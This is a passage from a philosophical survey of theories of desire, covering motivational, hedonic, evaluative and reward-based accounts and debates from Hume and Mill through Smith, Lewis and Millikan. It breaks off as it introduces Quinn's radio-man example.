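# What It Is to Want Something: Motivational, Hedonic, Reward-Based and Evaluative Theories of Desire

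## What a theory of desire has to explain

Desire is the state of mind of wanting something, such as a drink of water, news of an old friend or an end to a war. A theory of desire is an attempt to explain what that state is and how it differs from merely believing something about a thing or picturing it. Philosophers constantly use the notion in accounts of why people act, in decision theory, in theories of well-being, and in disputes over what gives anyone a reason to do anything, but they have spent much less effort on what a desire is. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna 2017) attributes this to the fact that most philosophers since David Hume have assumed that to desire something is to be inclined to pursue it, and few have defended the assumption in detail. Most of this literature treats "want" and "desire" as synonyms, although "desire" sounds stronger in ordinary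 English.

### A cup of tea

*Desire* (2009), Timothy Schroeder's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Nora, who wants a cup of tea. Schroeder has himself taken a side in the dispute over what desire is. Nora will make the tea unless something stops her, and even then she will feel an urge to. The thought of tea pleases her, and going without it is faintly unpleasant. Her mind keeps drifting back to it, and having some seems to her a good idea. If the tea turns out better than she expected, her brain also strengthens whatever led up to it, which makes her slightly more likely to go to that kettle again, though she is unlikely to notice this effect.

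Philosophers mostly accept this list but disagree about which item is the desire itself and which items usually accompany it. According to the motivational theory, for Nora to want tea is for her to be disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her some. A disposition can exist without being triggered, as a glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf, so Nora can want tea while she is stuck in a meeting. Hedonic theorists say she wants tea if she is disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to her that she has some or, in a recent version, to enjoy imagining that she has some. Evaluative theorists say that wanting tea is a matter of its seeming good to her. Some of them mean that she believes it is good, a version that David Lewis attacked with a formal proof in 1988. Others mean that it appears good to her whatever she believes, much as a stick in water appears bent even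 to someone who knows it is straight. Reward theorists say Nora wants tea if her mind uses the representation of her having tea to drive reward-based learning, the process by which a signal in the brain strengthens or weakens whatever led to an outcome.

The last thing to explain is why the mind drifts to what a person wants. The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a kind of desire in which a person's attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in favour of something. He claimed only that this is enough for a desire, not that all desires are like this. Because those considerations are apparent reasons, his proposal is close to the evaluative theory. Other philosophers don't choose among the features of desire. On a holistic theory, to want tea is to have enough of these features together, and there is no need to decide which matters most. The weakness of this view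 is that holistic theorists usually leave "enough" vague.

A theory that identifies desire with one feature has to explain why the others usually accompany it. A motivational theorist has to explain why people so reliably enjoy the thought of what they are disposed to get, and a hedonic theorist has to explain why people so reliably try to get what they enjoy thinking about. The usual way to test a theory is to imagine a case in which one feature is present without another. Suppose that Nora walks to the kettle at four every afternoon and makes tea, but takes no pleasure in it, sees nothing good in it, and could not say why she does it. Does she want the tea? Or suppose that she longs for the tea but is paralysed. Most of the famous counterexamples resemble one of these two cases, and how convincing they are depends on how sure the reader is about whether the person has the desire.

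### Objects, fit, and kinds of wanting

Most philosophers take a desire to be an attitude to a state of affairs, a way that things might be, even when the sentence reporting it names only an object. "Nora wants tea" doesn't specify whether she wants to own a cup or drink one, or whether she wants it soon or someday. If only drinking one soon would satisfy her, we lose little by saying that she wants *that she drink a cup of tea soon*. An owl that wants a vole presumably wants to eat it soon, too, though some doubt that an owl can grasp a proposition and would rather say that it simply wants the vole. Even the longer description of Nora's desire may be incomplete. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, she might protest that she has not got what she wanted if the tea is stale or laced with arsenic.

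Beliefs are also attitudes to states of affairs, so something else must distinguish desires from beliefs. The usual answer is direction of fit, which philosophers trace to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Anscombe's story of a shopper with a list and a detective who follows, writing down what goes into the basket. If a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's.

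Philosophers still dispute what the metaphor literally means. It might be a claim that beliefs ought to change to suit the world, and that the world ought, in some sense, to change to suit our desires. Mark Platts gave a well-known formula of this sort. People often quote it as Platts's own opinion, but Sobel and Copp, who criticise the whole idea, note that Platts never endorsed it. Or the metaphor might be a claim about causes, that desires tend to make the world match them and the world tends to make beliefs match it. Michael Smith built the best-known argument for the motivational theory on a causal reading.

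An argument from direction of fit to the motivational theory, however, starts from a premise that some rival theories reject. If wanting tea is a matter of tea's appearing good, then the desire can be right or wrong about tea, as a perception can. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Peter Carruthers accepts a similar consequence. He holds that a desire is a representation of an outcome with pleasure built into it, and that the pleasure represents, correctly or incorrectly, how much the outcome is worth to the creature in terms of survival. On his account, intentions formed by deciding and bare urges to move have the shopper's direction of fit, in which the world is supposed to match the mind, but the part of a desire that a person weighs in deciding does not. Carruthers also denies that desires are attitudes to propositions.

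Wanting something for itself is intrinsic desire, and wanting it as a means to something else is instrumental desire. The same desire can be both. A father may want his son to do well for the son's sake, and also because he himself would lose sleep otherwise. A third kind is what Schroeder calls a realizer desire. If Nora wants a hot drink and so wants tea, her desire for tea is a realizer desire, because drinking tea is a way of having a hot drink rather than a means to having one. Theorists mostly try to explain intrinsic desire and expect an account of the other two kinds to follow. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly, quoted in Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024), say that instrumental and realizer desires are "mere manifestations" of intrinsic desires combined with beliefs.

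Desires can also be standing or occurrent. Ben has wanted new skates for two months, but for most of that time the desire has been a standing one, with no effect on what he thinks, feels or does. It becomes occurrent, meaning that it does affect him in these ways, when he passes a shop window and starts counting his money. A person can have an occurrent desire without acting on it, as when someone making breakfast longs for bed the whole time. Some philosophers say that only occurrent desires are real, and that a so-called standing desire is just a tendency to have them. But standing desires seem to explain things, such as why a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen catches Nora's eye. She already wanted to try new teas before she saw it. Standing desires are hardest to explain for theories that define desire in terms of feeling, since a sleeping person feels little and still wants things.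 Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, responds that an occurrent desire is a feeling of pleasure and a standing desire is a disposition to have that feeling.

A theory of desire also has to explain why some desires are stronger than others. On the motivational theory, Nora wants tea more than coffee if she would choose the tea when she thought she could have only one, other things being equal. The hedonic theory measures strength by how much pleasure is involved, the evaluative theory by how good the thing seems, and the reward theory by how much learning it drives. All of these measures can vary while the desire seems to stay the same. Schroeder's example is a wish for a child's welfare. The idea of a dog biting the child may be far more upsetting than the idea of chicken pox, even to someone who thinks the two about equally bad for the child. A theory that identifies the desire with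 the feeling seems to imply that the person cares more in one case than in the other. Schroeder observes that the reward theory avoids this because it treats the feeling as only an effect of the desire. Holistic theories also avoid it, because they never base strength on a single symptom.

Decision theorists instead start from preferences between pairs of options and derive the strength of desires from them, using a method that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose Nora prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, and we set tea at 1 and water at 0. We then offer her a choice between coffee for certain and a gamble that gives tea with probability *p* and water otherwise, and adjust *p* until she does not care which she gets. If that happens at 0.7, coffee is at 0.7 on her scale. But people's preferences may not be stable enough for this method. In a 1971 experiment,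 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, each worth about four dollars on average but with different top prizes and penalties. People often chose one bet but, when asked to bid for each, offered more money for the other. So perhaps there is sometimes no fact about how much a person wants something that is independent of how the question is asked. John Pollock objected to starting from preferences at all. He calculated that a mind that stored only preferences would need at least a billion billion of them to hold what three hundred basic desires would, and concluded that brains must store desires.

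### Analysing a concept or finding a kind

Philosophers who disagree about Nora sometimes have different aims. One aim is to analyse the ordinary concept of desire by working out what competent speakers are committed to when they say that she wants tea. The evidence is what those speakers would say about real and invented cases, and a clear counterexample refutes the analysis.

The other job is to find out what desire is by treating it as a natural kind, as chemists treated water. People could recognize water as the clear stuff in rivers that quenches thirst long before chemists found that it was H₂O. Where the old description conflicted with that discovery, the discovery took precedence. Steam is water although no one can drink it, and a clear, drinkable liquid with some other chemical make-up would not be. Pober sets out the same procedure for the mind, drawing on work by Saul Kripke and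 Hilary Putnam on how such words get their meaning. The theorist starts with the role that everyone associates with desire, chiefly causing intentional action, and looks for what fills it in the brain. If a single system does, the theorist identifies desires with states of that system, and can then learn things about desire that the ordinary concept never contained. Arpaly and Schroeder say that intrinsic desires are "the things, whatever they turn out to be" behind the actions, feelings and thoughts that we associate with wanting. Schroeder looked at the brain's dopamine system and concluded that what fills the role is a learning mechanism.

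This procedure can fail, because one word may cover several kinds of thing. "Jade" names two different minerals, and Paul Griffiths, who brought the method to the study of emotion, concluded that "emotion" covers at least two kinds and should be dropped from scientific use. The same could be true of "desire."

A theory of desire can also succeed and still leave people unconvinced. On the reward theory, a creature that could represent sunny days and learn from them in the right way would want sunny days, even if it could neither move nor feel. Schroeder admits in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this theory is the least plausible of all before considering the evidence, since nobody learns what wanting is by hearing about reward-based learning. This is a serious objection to an analysis of the concept of desire. A theorist of natural kinds can dismiss it, as a chemist can dismiss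 the complaint that nobody learns the word "water" by hearing about hydrogen, but must first argue that desire has a hidden nature, since many things we have words for, such as chairs and weekends, do not.

### Socrates, Hume and Mill

Three of the modern theories have much older relatives. In Plato's *Meno* (quoted here in W. R. M. Lamb's translation, from Tufts University's Perseus library), Meno defines virtue as desiring honourable things and being able to get them. Socrates replies that the desiring part adds nothing, because everyone desires good things. When Meno objects that some people desire bad things, Socrates answers that some of them mistake the bad things for good ones, so they are really after something good. The others know that the things are bad, so they must also know that they will be harmed and that harm makes people miserable, and nobody wants to be miserable. He concludes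 that "nobody desires evil", though Rachel Barney warns in *Plato on the Desire for the Good* that "evil" is a misleading translation of a word that just means bad, with no special reference to morals. The step about misery is weak, because a person can want a fourth drink while knowing that it will bring a hangover they will hate. Barney answers that Plato needs only a milder claim, that we are drawn to a thing because we take it to be valuable in some way, with no thought of our overall happiness. This claim is the ancestor of the evaluative theory but falls short of it, because someone could accept that we never want anything without seeing some good in it (the thesis philosophers call the guise of the good) and still deny that wanting something *is* seeing good in it.

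In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason alone never moves anybody. A merchant can work out by reasoning what he owes, but he will not pay unless he cares about paying. Reason, Hume writes, "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." A passion, which for Hume includes desire, can be called unreasonable only loosely, when it rests on a false belief about what exists or about what will bring about the end. Otherwise, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Hume adds that some desires are so calm that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel, which anticipates the motivational theory. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, credits him with much of the now standard picture, in which belief and desire together produce action and desire is defined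 by its role in producing it, with no need for any particular feeling. But parts of the *Treatise* fit this picture poorly. Hume derives attraction and aversion from the prospect of pleasure and pain, which suits a hedonic theorist better. He also says that a passion represents nothing, and has no more reference to an object than being over five feet tall does. Modern followers, who say that Nora's desire is *for* her drinking tea, have had to drop that claim.

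In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill claimed that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two parts of the same phenomenon", and that it is impossible to desire anything except in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant. He thought careful self-observation, checked against observation of others, would confirm this. Mill accepts that people want money, fame and virtue for their own sakes, which is the obvious difficulty for his view. He explains that money starts out as a means, but through long association with what it buys, the miser comes to want it for itself, and it becomes part of his happiness. (Schroeder gives a similar explanation, with reward-based learning in place of association, in which a baby comes to want its mother's presence for itself because food and a dry bottom have so often followed it.) Mill also grants that a person of fixed purpose may carry on with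 no thought of pleasure. He attributes such cases to will, which begins as desire and hardens into habit. This concession limits what his theory of desire can explain, because it allows a good deal of purposeful action to happen without desire.

Mill's chapter conflates two claims. Psychological hedonism is the claim that people ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain, while the hedonic theory is a claim about what *wanting* is. Henry Sidgwick observes in *Methods of Ethics* that if "pleasant" just means whatever attracts the will, it is a tautology that we desire what is pleasant, but if it means a kind of feeling, it is very much open to question whether our desires always aim at that feeling. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, likewise treats psychological hedonism as an empirical claim about psychology, which conceptual analysis could not settle.

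In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) uses a glass of port to distinguish the cause of a desire from its object. The idea of drinking the port pleases him now, and that pleasure helps to cause his desire, but the desire is for the port. If it were only for pleasure, nothing about the desire would lead the drinker to choose wine over wormwood. Moore borrows a phrase from F. H. Bradley to make the point that a pleasant thought differs from the thought of a pleasure. Moore suggests that pleasure is a cause of desire, whereas a hedonic theorist goes further and says that the tendency to take pleasure in the thing is the desire, while agreeing with Moore about what the desire is for. Smithies quotes Mill's "two parts" with approval but also insists that we want many things besides pleasure for their own sake.

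On the hedonic theory, a mother's desire for her daughter to recover consists in a tendency to be glad at the thought, but she may still want only the recovery and nothing for herself. Someone could also consistently hold that pleasure is all Nora ever wants, and that her wanting it is only a disposition to pursue it.

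## Desire as a disposition to act: from Anscombe to Smith and after

### From trying to being disposed

Philosophers who explain desire by action usually start from Anscombe's remark in *Intention* (1957) that the primitive sign of wanting is "trying to get". Her example is a dog that smells meat on the other side of a door and scratches at the door. Anyone watching can tell that the dog wants the meat without knowing how the dog feels. Anscombe did not offer the remark as a definition. She distinguished wanting from idle wishes and hopes, and Bond, in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes her further requirement that a man must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". Later motivational theorists kept the link between wanting and trying to get but dropped this requirement.

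Someone can crave a mango late at night without being willing to go out for one, so wanting is not the same as trying. On the simplest motivational theory, a creature instead desires *p* if it is disposed to act in a way that brings *p* about. The person with the craving has such a disposition, since they would eat a mango if there were one in the kitchen. A standard counterexample, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is a woman who is disposed to speak in a way that makes her stutter but does not want to stutter.

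The usual fix is to add belief to the definition, so that a creature desires *p* if it is disposed to do whatever it *believes* is likely to bring *p* about. The stutterer then no longer counts as wanting to stutter, because her stutter does not depend on any belief about how to produce one. If she came to believe that talking faster would make her stutter more, she would not speed up for that reason. The revised definition also explains why the same desire can lead to different kinds of behaviour. Someone who wants a mango will go to the fridge, the shop or a friend's house depending on where she thinks the mangoes are.

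### Defining belief and desire together

If desire is defined partly in terms of belief, belief needs its own account, and the obvious account mentions desire. To believe that the shop is shut is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would serve one's desires if it were shut. Robert Stalnaker accepted this circularity in *Inquiry* (1984) and defined the two states together. A person desires that *p* if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make *p* true if all her beliefs were true. She believes that *p* if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if *p* and all her other beliefs were true. Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, explains that Stalnaker could not take either state for granted because he wanted to show how a purely physical thing could represent the world.

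Suppose Nora is offered two covered cups, one of tea and one of coffee, and takes the one on the left. She may want tea and believe that the left cup holds tea, or want coffee and believe that it holds coffee. Either way she fits the definition, because taking that cup would get her what she wants if her belief were true. Or she may want to please her aunt, who she thinks poured the cup on the left. If we take the covers off and Nora still takes the tea, the simplest explanation is that she wants tea, but she might want coffee and have the two drinks confused. Each thing she does rules out some pairs of belief and desire, but someone willing to credit her with strange enough beliefs can go on crediting her with almost any desire.

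A theorist of this kind therefore can't check for one desire at a time. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, put it, the thing to check is whether a system's total set of dispositions is that of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. (They place this view close to Daniel Dennett's, on which a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict it well by treating it as a rational agent.)

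Stalnaker's own remedy was to add a second condition on belief, concerning its causes. Tree rings indicate a tree's age because, in normal conditions, a tree has forty rings only if it is forty years old, and has them because it is. Similarly, Stalnaker says, we believe that *p* when we are in a state that in optimal conditions we would be in only if *p*, and because of *p* or something that entails it. Nora watched her aunt pour tea into the left cup, and people with good eyes in good light get into the state she is in only when there is tea in the cup. That settles what she believes, which together with what she does settles what she wants. The account therefore depends on what counts as optimal conditions. Plenty of beliefs come from rumour or wishful thinking, and a theorist has to specify the optimal conditions for these without mentioning any further beliefs. Stalnaker gives desire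 no causal condition of its own, so an error about what Nora believes becomes an error about what she wants.

Stanley also objects to Stalnaker's view that the content of a belief or desire is the set of possible worlds (ways things could be) in which what is believed or desired is true. The evening star and the morning star are both Venus, so on this view the belief that one is visible is the belief that the other is. Similarly, a child may badly want to see the evening star and not care at all about seeing the morning star, yet on this view there seems to be only one desire for her to have or lack. Stalnaker knew about such cases but thought his account of belief and desire was good enough to justify explaining them away.

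David Lewis treated the circle differently. In a 1972 paper, *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, he imagines a detective who tells the assembled household that X, Y and Z conspired to commit a murder, and recounts who did what. The story defines all three names together, although it describes X partly by what X did with Y, and the household can then discover that Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit. Lewis proposed that we learn the words for mental states in the same way. Take everything that everyone knows about belief and desire: that seeing rain usually makes people believe that it is raining, that someone who wants tea and thinks that boiling the kettle will help tends to boil the kettle, that people usually like the thought of what they want. Write it all as one long statement, T(belief, desire). Then put variables in place of the mental words:

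*There are states x and y such that T(x, y).*

Desire is whatever state *y* turns out to be. (A full version would also replace every other mental word, including "like" and "thought".) The circularity is harmless, because once variables replace the mental words, none are left to explain. A state counts as desire if it does most of what T describes and no other state does it better. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, finds the same idea in Lewis's account of language, on which the correct interpretation of a person's whole theory of the world is the admissible one that comes closest to making that theory true.

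This is functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. It is not quite the motivational theory, because producing action is a large part of the role Lewis gives desire but not all of it, and so his view has something in common with the holistic theory. He also held that a state need only play its role in a population generally, not in each individual. This helps with a paralysed Nora, who may no longer be disposed to do anything but still wants tea if she is in the state that usually makes people fetch it. Lewis accepted an odd consequence in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980). A madman could be in pain although his pain only turned his mind to mathematics and he did not mind it, because he would be in the state that plays the role of pain in other people. By the same reasoning, a madman could want tea without being inclined to get it or pleased at the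 thought.

Lewis's method removes the circle but does not tell us whether Nora wants tea, or wants coffee and mistakes the tea for it. To settle that, he relied on a principle of charity, set out in his 1974 paper *Radical Interpretation*, which says we should credit a person with the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with her evidence and upbringing. Nora has been around tea all her life, so we shouldn't suppose that she mistakes it for coffee. Everyone interprets people this way, but it is a problem for anyone who hoped to define wanting by behaviour alone, because the interpreter now needs some idea of what it is *reasonable* to want.

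### Smith's argument, and acting from duty

Stalnaker and Lewis describe the role desires play in producing action. Michael Smith argued, in a 1987 article and then in *The Moral Problem* (1994), that only desires can play this role, and in particular that belief alone can never move anyone to act. Suppose you keep standing on somebody's foot because you want to hurt him and believe that this hurts. Smith calls the desire and the belief together your motivating reason, the psychological state that explains what you do, whether or not anything justifies it.

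Smith first turns direction of fit into a claim about what makes mental states last or disappear. If Nora believes that the kettle is full and then sees that it is empty, the belief tends to go. If she wants the kettle to be full and sees that it is empty, the desire tends to stay, and it disposes her to fill the kettle. His argument, as Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, sets it out, then runs like this:

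1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit.
3. To be in a state that the world has to fit is to desire something.

So everyone who acts for a motivating reason desires something. People resist step 3 most. Moral judgements look like beliefs, because people give them up when they find good reason to think them false, yet they also seem to motivate people. So perhaps there are states with both directions of fit, which philosophers call "besires". Smith replies that a besire would be incoherent, because the same state would have to both vanish and persist when the person saw that *p* was false.

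Bromwich and Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, give the same answer, which seems right. What a person believes differs from what she is moved to bring about. Someone who believes that racism is wrong is moved to reduce racism, not to make it wrong. A single state could therefore, without contradiction, tend to disappear given evidence that racism is fine and also dispose her to reduce racism.

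Smith's fallback argument is that moral judgement and motivation must be separate states, because depression or weakness of will can remove all of a person's motivation while leaving her moral outlook unchanged. Bromwich replies that he merely assumes the outlook survives. Research on depression finds that people see themselves, their surroundings and their future more bleakly than the facts warrant, and perhaps their moral beliefs are damaged as well. But a person can think badly of herself without losing her beliefs about her duties. A woman who lies in bed thinking that she is a bad daughter for not visiting her mother still seems to believe that she ought to visit. Smith's argument is the stronger one here, though it only shows that judgement and motivation are separable in people who are ill or weak-willed.

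Bromwich's more ambitious claim is that every belief can motivate. She imagines Margot, who supposedly believes that the flatback turtle is endangered. Yet Margot shakes her head when a colleague asks whether she knew this, draws no conclusions from it, and is not surprised to read either that the turtle is endangered or that it isn't. It is hard to see in what sense she believes it. Bromwich concludes that believing anything partly consists in having dispositions. This is plausible, but she has to add that Margot has no wish to be dishonest, because the same belief would dispose an honest colleague to nod and a liar to shake her head. What a belief disposes someone to do therefore seems to depend on what she wants, as Stalnaker's definition implies.

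Ordinary cases of duty raise the harder question of whether the person has a desire at all. A father goes to a tedious school meeting because he thinks he ought to, and says sincerely that he doesn't want to go. John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon are among those who think such a judgement can move a person without an earlier desire. McDowell called the opposing view, that desire drives every action, "hydraulic", and Lauria and Deonna repeat the word with some sympathy. A motivational theorist can reply that the father *did* want to go, because he was disposed to do what he believed would get him there, and wanting is just having such a disposition.

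This reply, however, makes the theory true by definition. Piper, in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, objects that if doing something is enough to prove that I wanted its end, then I can look carefully at my own motives, find no such desire, and still have to be told that I had it. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes that philosophers often do use "desire" in this technical way, to mean any state that motivates. (Wayne Davis went further and argued that the ordinary word has two senses, in only one of which the father wants to go.) According to Holton, Smith made a related move in 1987. Because hopes and wishes also have the shopper's direction of fit, Smith restated his claim in terms of "pro-attitudes", a broader term of Donald Davidson's. But the theory is informative only if desires have features that other motivating states could lack, and Holton doubts that every action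 comes from a state with those features. His example is intentions, which seem to move us but feel different from desires and are under our control in a way that desires aren't.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still holds that a desire and a means-end belief explain every action, and he has an answer to Piper. When a man helps somebody in need, he thinks about her need for help. His desire to help people causes the action from the background and need not come to his attention. So the father's failure to find a desire when he looks is not good evidence that he has none. This is fair, but if the only evidence for the background desire is that he went to the meeting, Piper's complaint still applies. Smith's essay contains one possible way out. He describes intrinsic desire as constituted by both a disposition to be pleased at imagining a thing and a disposition to act for it.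 On that view, whether the father has the desire depends partly on whether he would be pleased to imagine the school's parents turning up for one another, and he might not be, but the view is no longer a purely motivational theory.

Neil Sinhababu defends a stronger Humean theory than Smith's. He holds that action requires a desire, that the only other mental state it requires is a belief about means to ends, and that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire. Philip Pettit replied within months, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith's arguments did not settle the matter in the Humeans' favour. That still seems a reasonable verdict on the argument from direction of fit. The argument shows that wanting differs from believing, which few people deny, but it leaves open whether a belief about duty can produce a motive by itself.

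### The tennis player and what desires are for

Dennis Stampe described a case that the repaired definition wrongly counts as a desire. A tennis player believes that if he serves in a particular way he will double-fault, missing both of his permitted serves and losing the point. The thought unnerves him so much that he becomes disposed to serve in that way. He is now disposed to do what he believes will make him double-fault, though he very much wants not to.

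A defender can point to the word "whatever" in the definition. Someone who really wanted to double-fault would be disposed to do it by any easy means, such as hitting both balls into the stands, and this player is not. But the word also causes trouble for the definition in a case from Grant and Phillips-Brown's *Getting what you want*. Millie is eating a cookie and wants to drink some milk, but the milk in the fridge has gone off. She believes that the only way to drink milk now is to drink sour milk, and she isn't disposed to do that. One reply is that she *is* disposed to drink it but other desires, such as not to be sick, stop her, just as Portia may be disposed to buy a Porsche but not buy one because she also wants to avoid financial ruin. Grant and Phillips-Brown don't think that Millie is like Portia. On their view, Millie's disposition extends only to certain kinds of milk from the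 start.

If they are right, a person who wants something need not be disposed to do whatever would bring it about, and the definition has to replace "whatever" with something like "enough of the things". It is unclear how many is enough, and a definition loose enough to include Millie may also include the tennis player, who is disposed to use one method. It would probably help to require that a desire cause action in the right way, through the person's choosing the action as a means and not through an attack of nerves. Davidson insisted on a condition like this for all explanations by belief and desire, but nobody has spelled it out to general satisfaction.

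Ruth Millikan (1984) and David Papineau (1987) avoid the problem by replacing dispositions with functions. A heart makes a noise and pumps blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. A heart that has stopped working still has that function. On their theories, a desire is a state whose function is to bring about its own satisfaction, or one whose satisfaction is how the systems that produce action perform their function. The tennis player's belief may cause double faults, but that is not the function of beliefs about serving, so he doesn't want to double-fault. A paralysed person can still want tea, because the desire keeps its function even when it can't lead to action.

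The theory also has to explain how a new desire, such as wanting a Porsche, can have a function when no one's ancestors were selected for having it. Millikan compares such desires to a chameleon's colors. A chameleon may turn a shade that no chameleon has been before, and that shade still has the function of matching the background, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching whatever background there is. The mechanism that produces desires can give them functions in the same way. It follows from the theory that a creature with no history has no functions, and so no desires. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled an exact double of Nora, as in Davidson's thought experiment, then on this theory the double would walk to the kettle, make tea and drink it without wanting any. Millikan accepts this, but most people who hear the story do not. Their reaction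 is a serious problem for the theory as an analysis of the ordinary concept of desire, but a less serious one if desire is a natural kind whose nature is biological.

Defining desire by its function does not resolve the case of the father at the school meeting. A belief that something is one's duty might well have the function of getting one to do it. The belief would then be a desire by this definition, and McDowell could say that the definition was wrong.

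### Wanting what no action could bring about

The stutterer and the tennis player have dispositions without desires, but other people seem to have desires without the matching dispositions. Someone might want pi to be a rational number (a ratio of two whole numbers), which it provably isn't, or want never to have been born. Nobody could do anything to satisfy these desires. In other cases the person could act, but acting would spoil the result. Someone wants a committee to decide in her favour whatever she does, or a father wants his daughter to pass her exams on her own. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, calls these desires "self-passive" and explains why they are puzzling. If wanting something means being disposed to bring it about, then a person with such a desire is disposed to interfere and so to prevent what he wants. That would make the desire absurd, which it plainly isn't.

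Wall argues that self-passive desires are not counterexamples to the motivational theory, once we look closely at what the person wants and what the theory claims. This could work for the father. He can find his daughter a quiet room, keep the answer book out of sight and stop himself from leaning over her shoulder, because he believes these things will help her to pass unaided. If he were not disposed to do any of them, we would wonder whether he cared about her passing on her own.

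This won't help with pi or with never having been born, but motivational theorists have two replies here. The first is that these attitudes are wishes, which resemble desires but are a different state. Anscombe would have agreed, but Galen Strawson would not. He imagines the Weather Watchers, rooted creatures who care intensely about the weather but cannot act at all, and thinks they obviously have desires. The reply also draws the line between wishing and wanting in an awkward place. A prisoner wants to be released and is working on his appeal. When the last court turns him down, he believes that nothing he does will make any difference. On this view, his desire became a wish when he heard the verdict, although he longs for the same thing, thinks about it as often and would be just as happy to get it.

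The other reply is that the dispositions exist but stay idle. If the person who wants pi to be rational came to believe that she could make it so by pressing a button, surely she would press it. Reasonable people never come to believe such a thing, so the disposition never shows itself, just as a glass left at the back of a cupboard never breaks. Milligan objects in *Whimsical Desires* that one can find a disposition behind any desire by making its triggering conditions broad enough. The comparison with the glass supports him. We call something fragile when it would break in fairly ordinary conditions, so we don't call steel fragile, even though a steel bar would break if something hit it hard enough. Somebody who thought that a button could alter arithmetic would have to differ from the actual person in a great many ways, so what she would do is rather weak evidence of what the actual person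 wants now.

The idle-disposition reply is most convincing where the person could easily have been in a position to act, and it gets weaker as the imagined circumstances get stranger. It works for the prisoner, who would walk through an open gate if he were shown one. Applied to pi, it looks like an attempt to save the theory.

### Reading strength from choice

Motivational theorists can give a more exact account of how strong desires are than their rivals, because they can use the mathematics of choice. On the scale that von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gave Nora, tea is at 1, coffee at 0.7 and water at 0. Now add hot chocolate. Suppose that she is indifferent between a hot chocolate and an even chance of coffee or water. Then chocolate is at

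0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35.

This yields a prediction about a choice she has never faced. If we offer her either a hot chocolate or a gamble with a 0.4 chance of tea and otherwise water, the gamble is worth 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which is more than the chocolate's 0.35, so she should take the gamble. If she takes the chocolate instead, these numbers do not describe her preferences, and perhaps no assignment of numbers does.

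The zero and the size of the units are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If we multiply every number by 10 and add 3, so that tea is at 13, coffee at 10, chocolate at 6.5 and water at 3, every prediction stays the same. For example, a 0.7 chance of tea and otherwise water is still worth as much as coffee, since 0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 3 = 10. But the ratio of tea's number to chocolate's falls from almost three to exactly two, so it doesn't measure how many times more Nora wants tea than chocolate. Ratios between gaps stay the same, and on both scales the gap between tea and coffee is three sevenths of the gap between coffee and water.

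All this assumes that Nora believes the odds we quote. If we say the chance of tea is 0.7 and she suspects it is 0.6, her indifference between that gamble and coffee puts coffee at 0.6. As with the two cups, one choice fits many combinations of confidence and desire. Frank Ramsey had solved much of this problem in a 1926 paper, *Truth and Probability*. His method starts with something Nora doesn't care about in itself, such as whether a certain coin lands heads. We offer her tea if it lands heads and water if it lands tails, or the same bet with the prizes swapped. If she prefers tea to water and has no preference between the two bets, she must think heads and tails equally likely. We then know one of her degrees of belief before we know the strength of any of her desires, and we can use the coin to measure those. A drink that she ranks level with the first bet is halfway between water and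 tea, another coin toss finds what is halfway between that drink and tea, and so on as finely as we like. Once we have the scale for her desires, we can use other bets to find how confident she is of anything else. Ramsey still had to assume that she understands the bets and chooses what has the highest expected value, and an interpreter who doubts either has the same problem as Stalnaker's interpreter.

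The same arithmetic links the strength of a desire for an end to the strength of desires for the means. If Nora is 90 per cent sure that there is tea in the kitchen and 50 per cent sure that the café is open, then other things being equal she should be nearly twice as keen to go to the kitchen. Smith counts this as a standard of rationality, so people can fail to meet it, and they are open to criticism when their instrumental desires are out of proportion to their intrinsic desires and their confidence. A person who spends an evening on a small errand and neglects what she cares about most does not show by her choices how strongly she wants each thing for itself. Her choices would show this if we defined the strongest desire as the one she acts on, but then nobody could act against a stronger desire, and weakness of will would be impossible.

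Desires that no action could serve are also a problem here. A widower may wish far more strongly that his wife had lived than that he had learned the piano as a boy, but no one can offer him a gamble with either as the prize. To make sense of this difference in strength, a motivational theorist has to ask what he would choose if such gambles were possible.

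## Desire as seeing something as good: from Stampe and Quinn to the present

### The man who turns on radios

The widower wants something that he can do nothing about. Warren Quinn, an American moral philosopher, imagined the reverse in *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993). He asks us to suppose that he is in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else, and turning on radios isn't a means to some other end. The state consists only of this disposition. Philosophers now call the person in this example the radio man.

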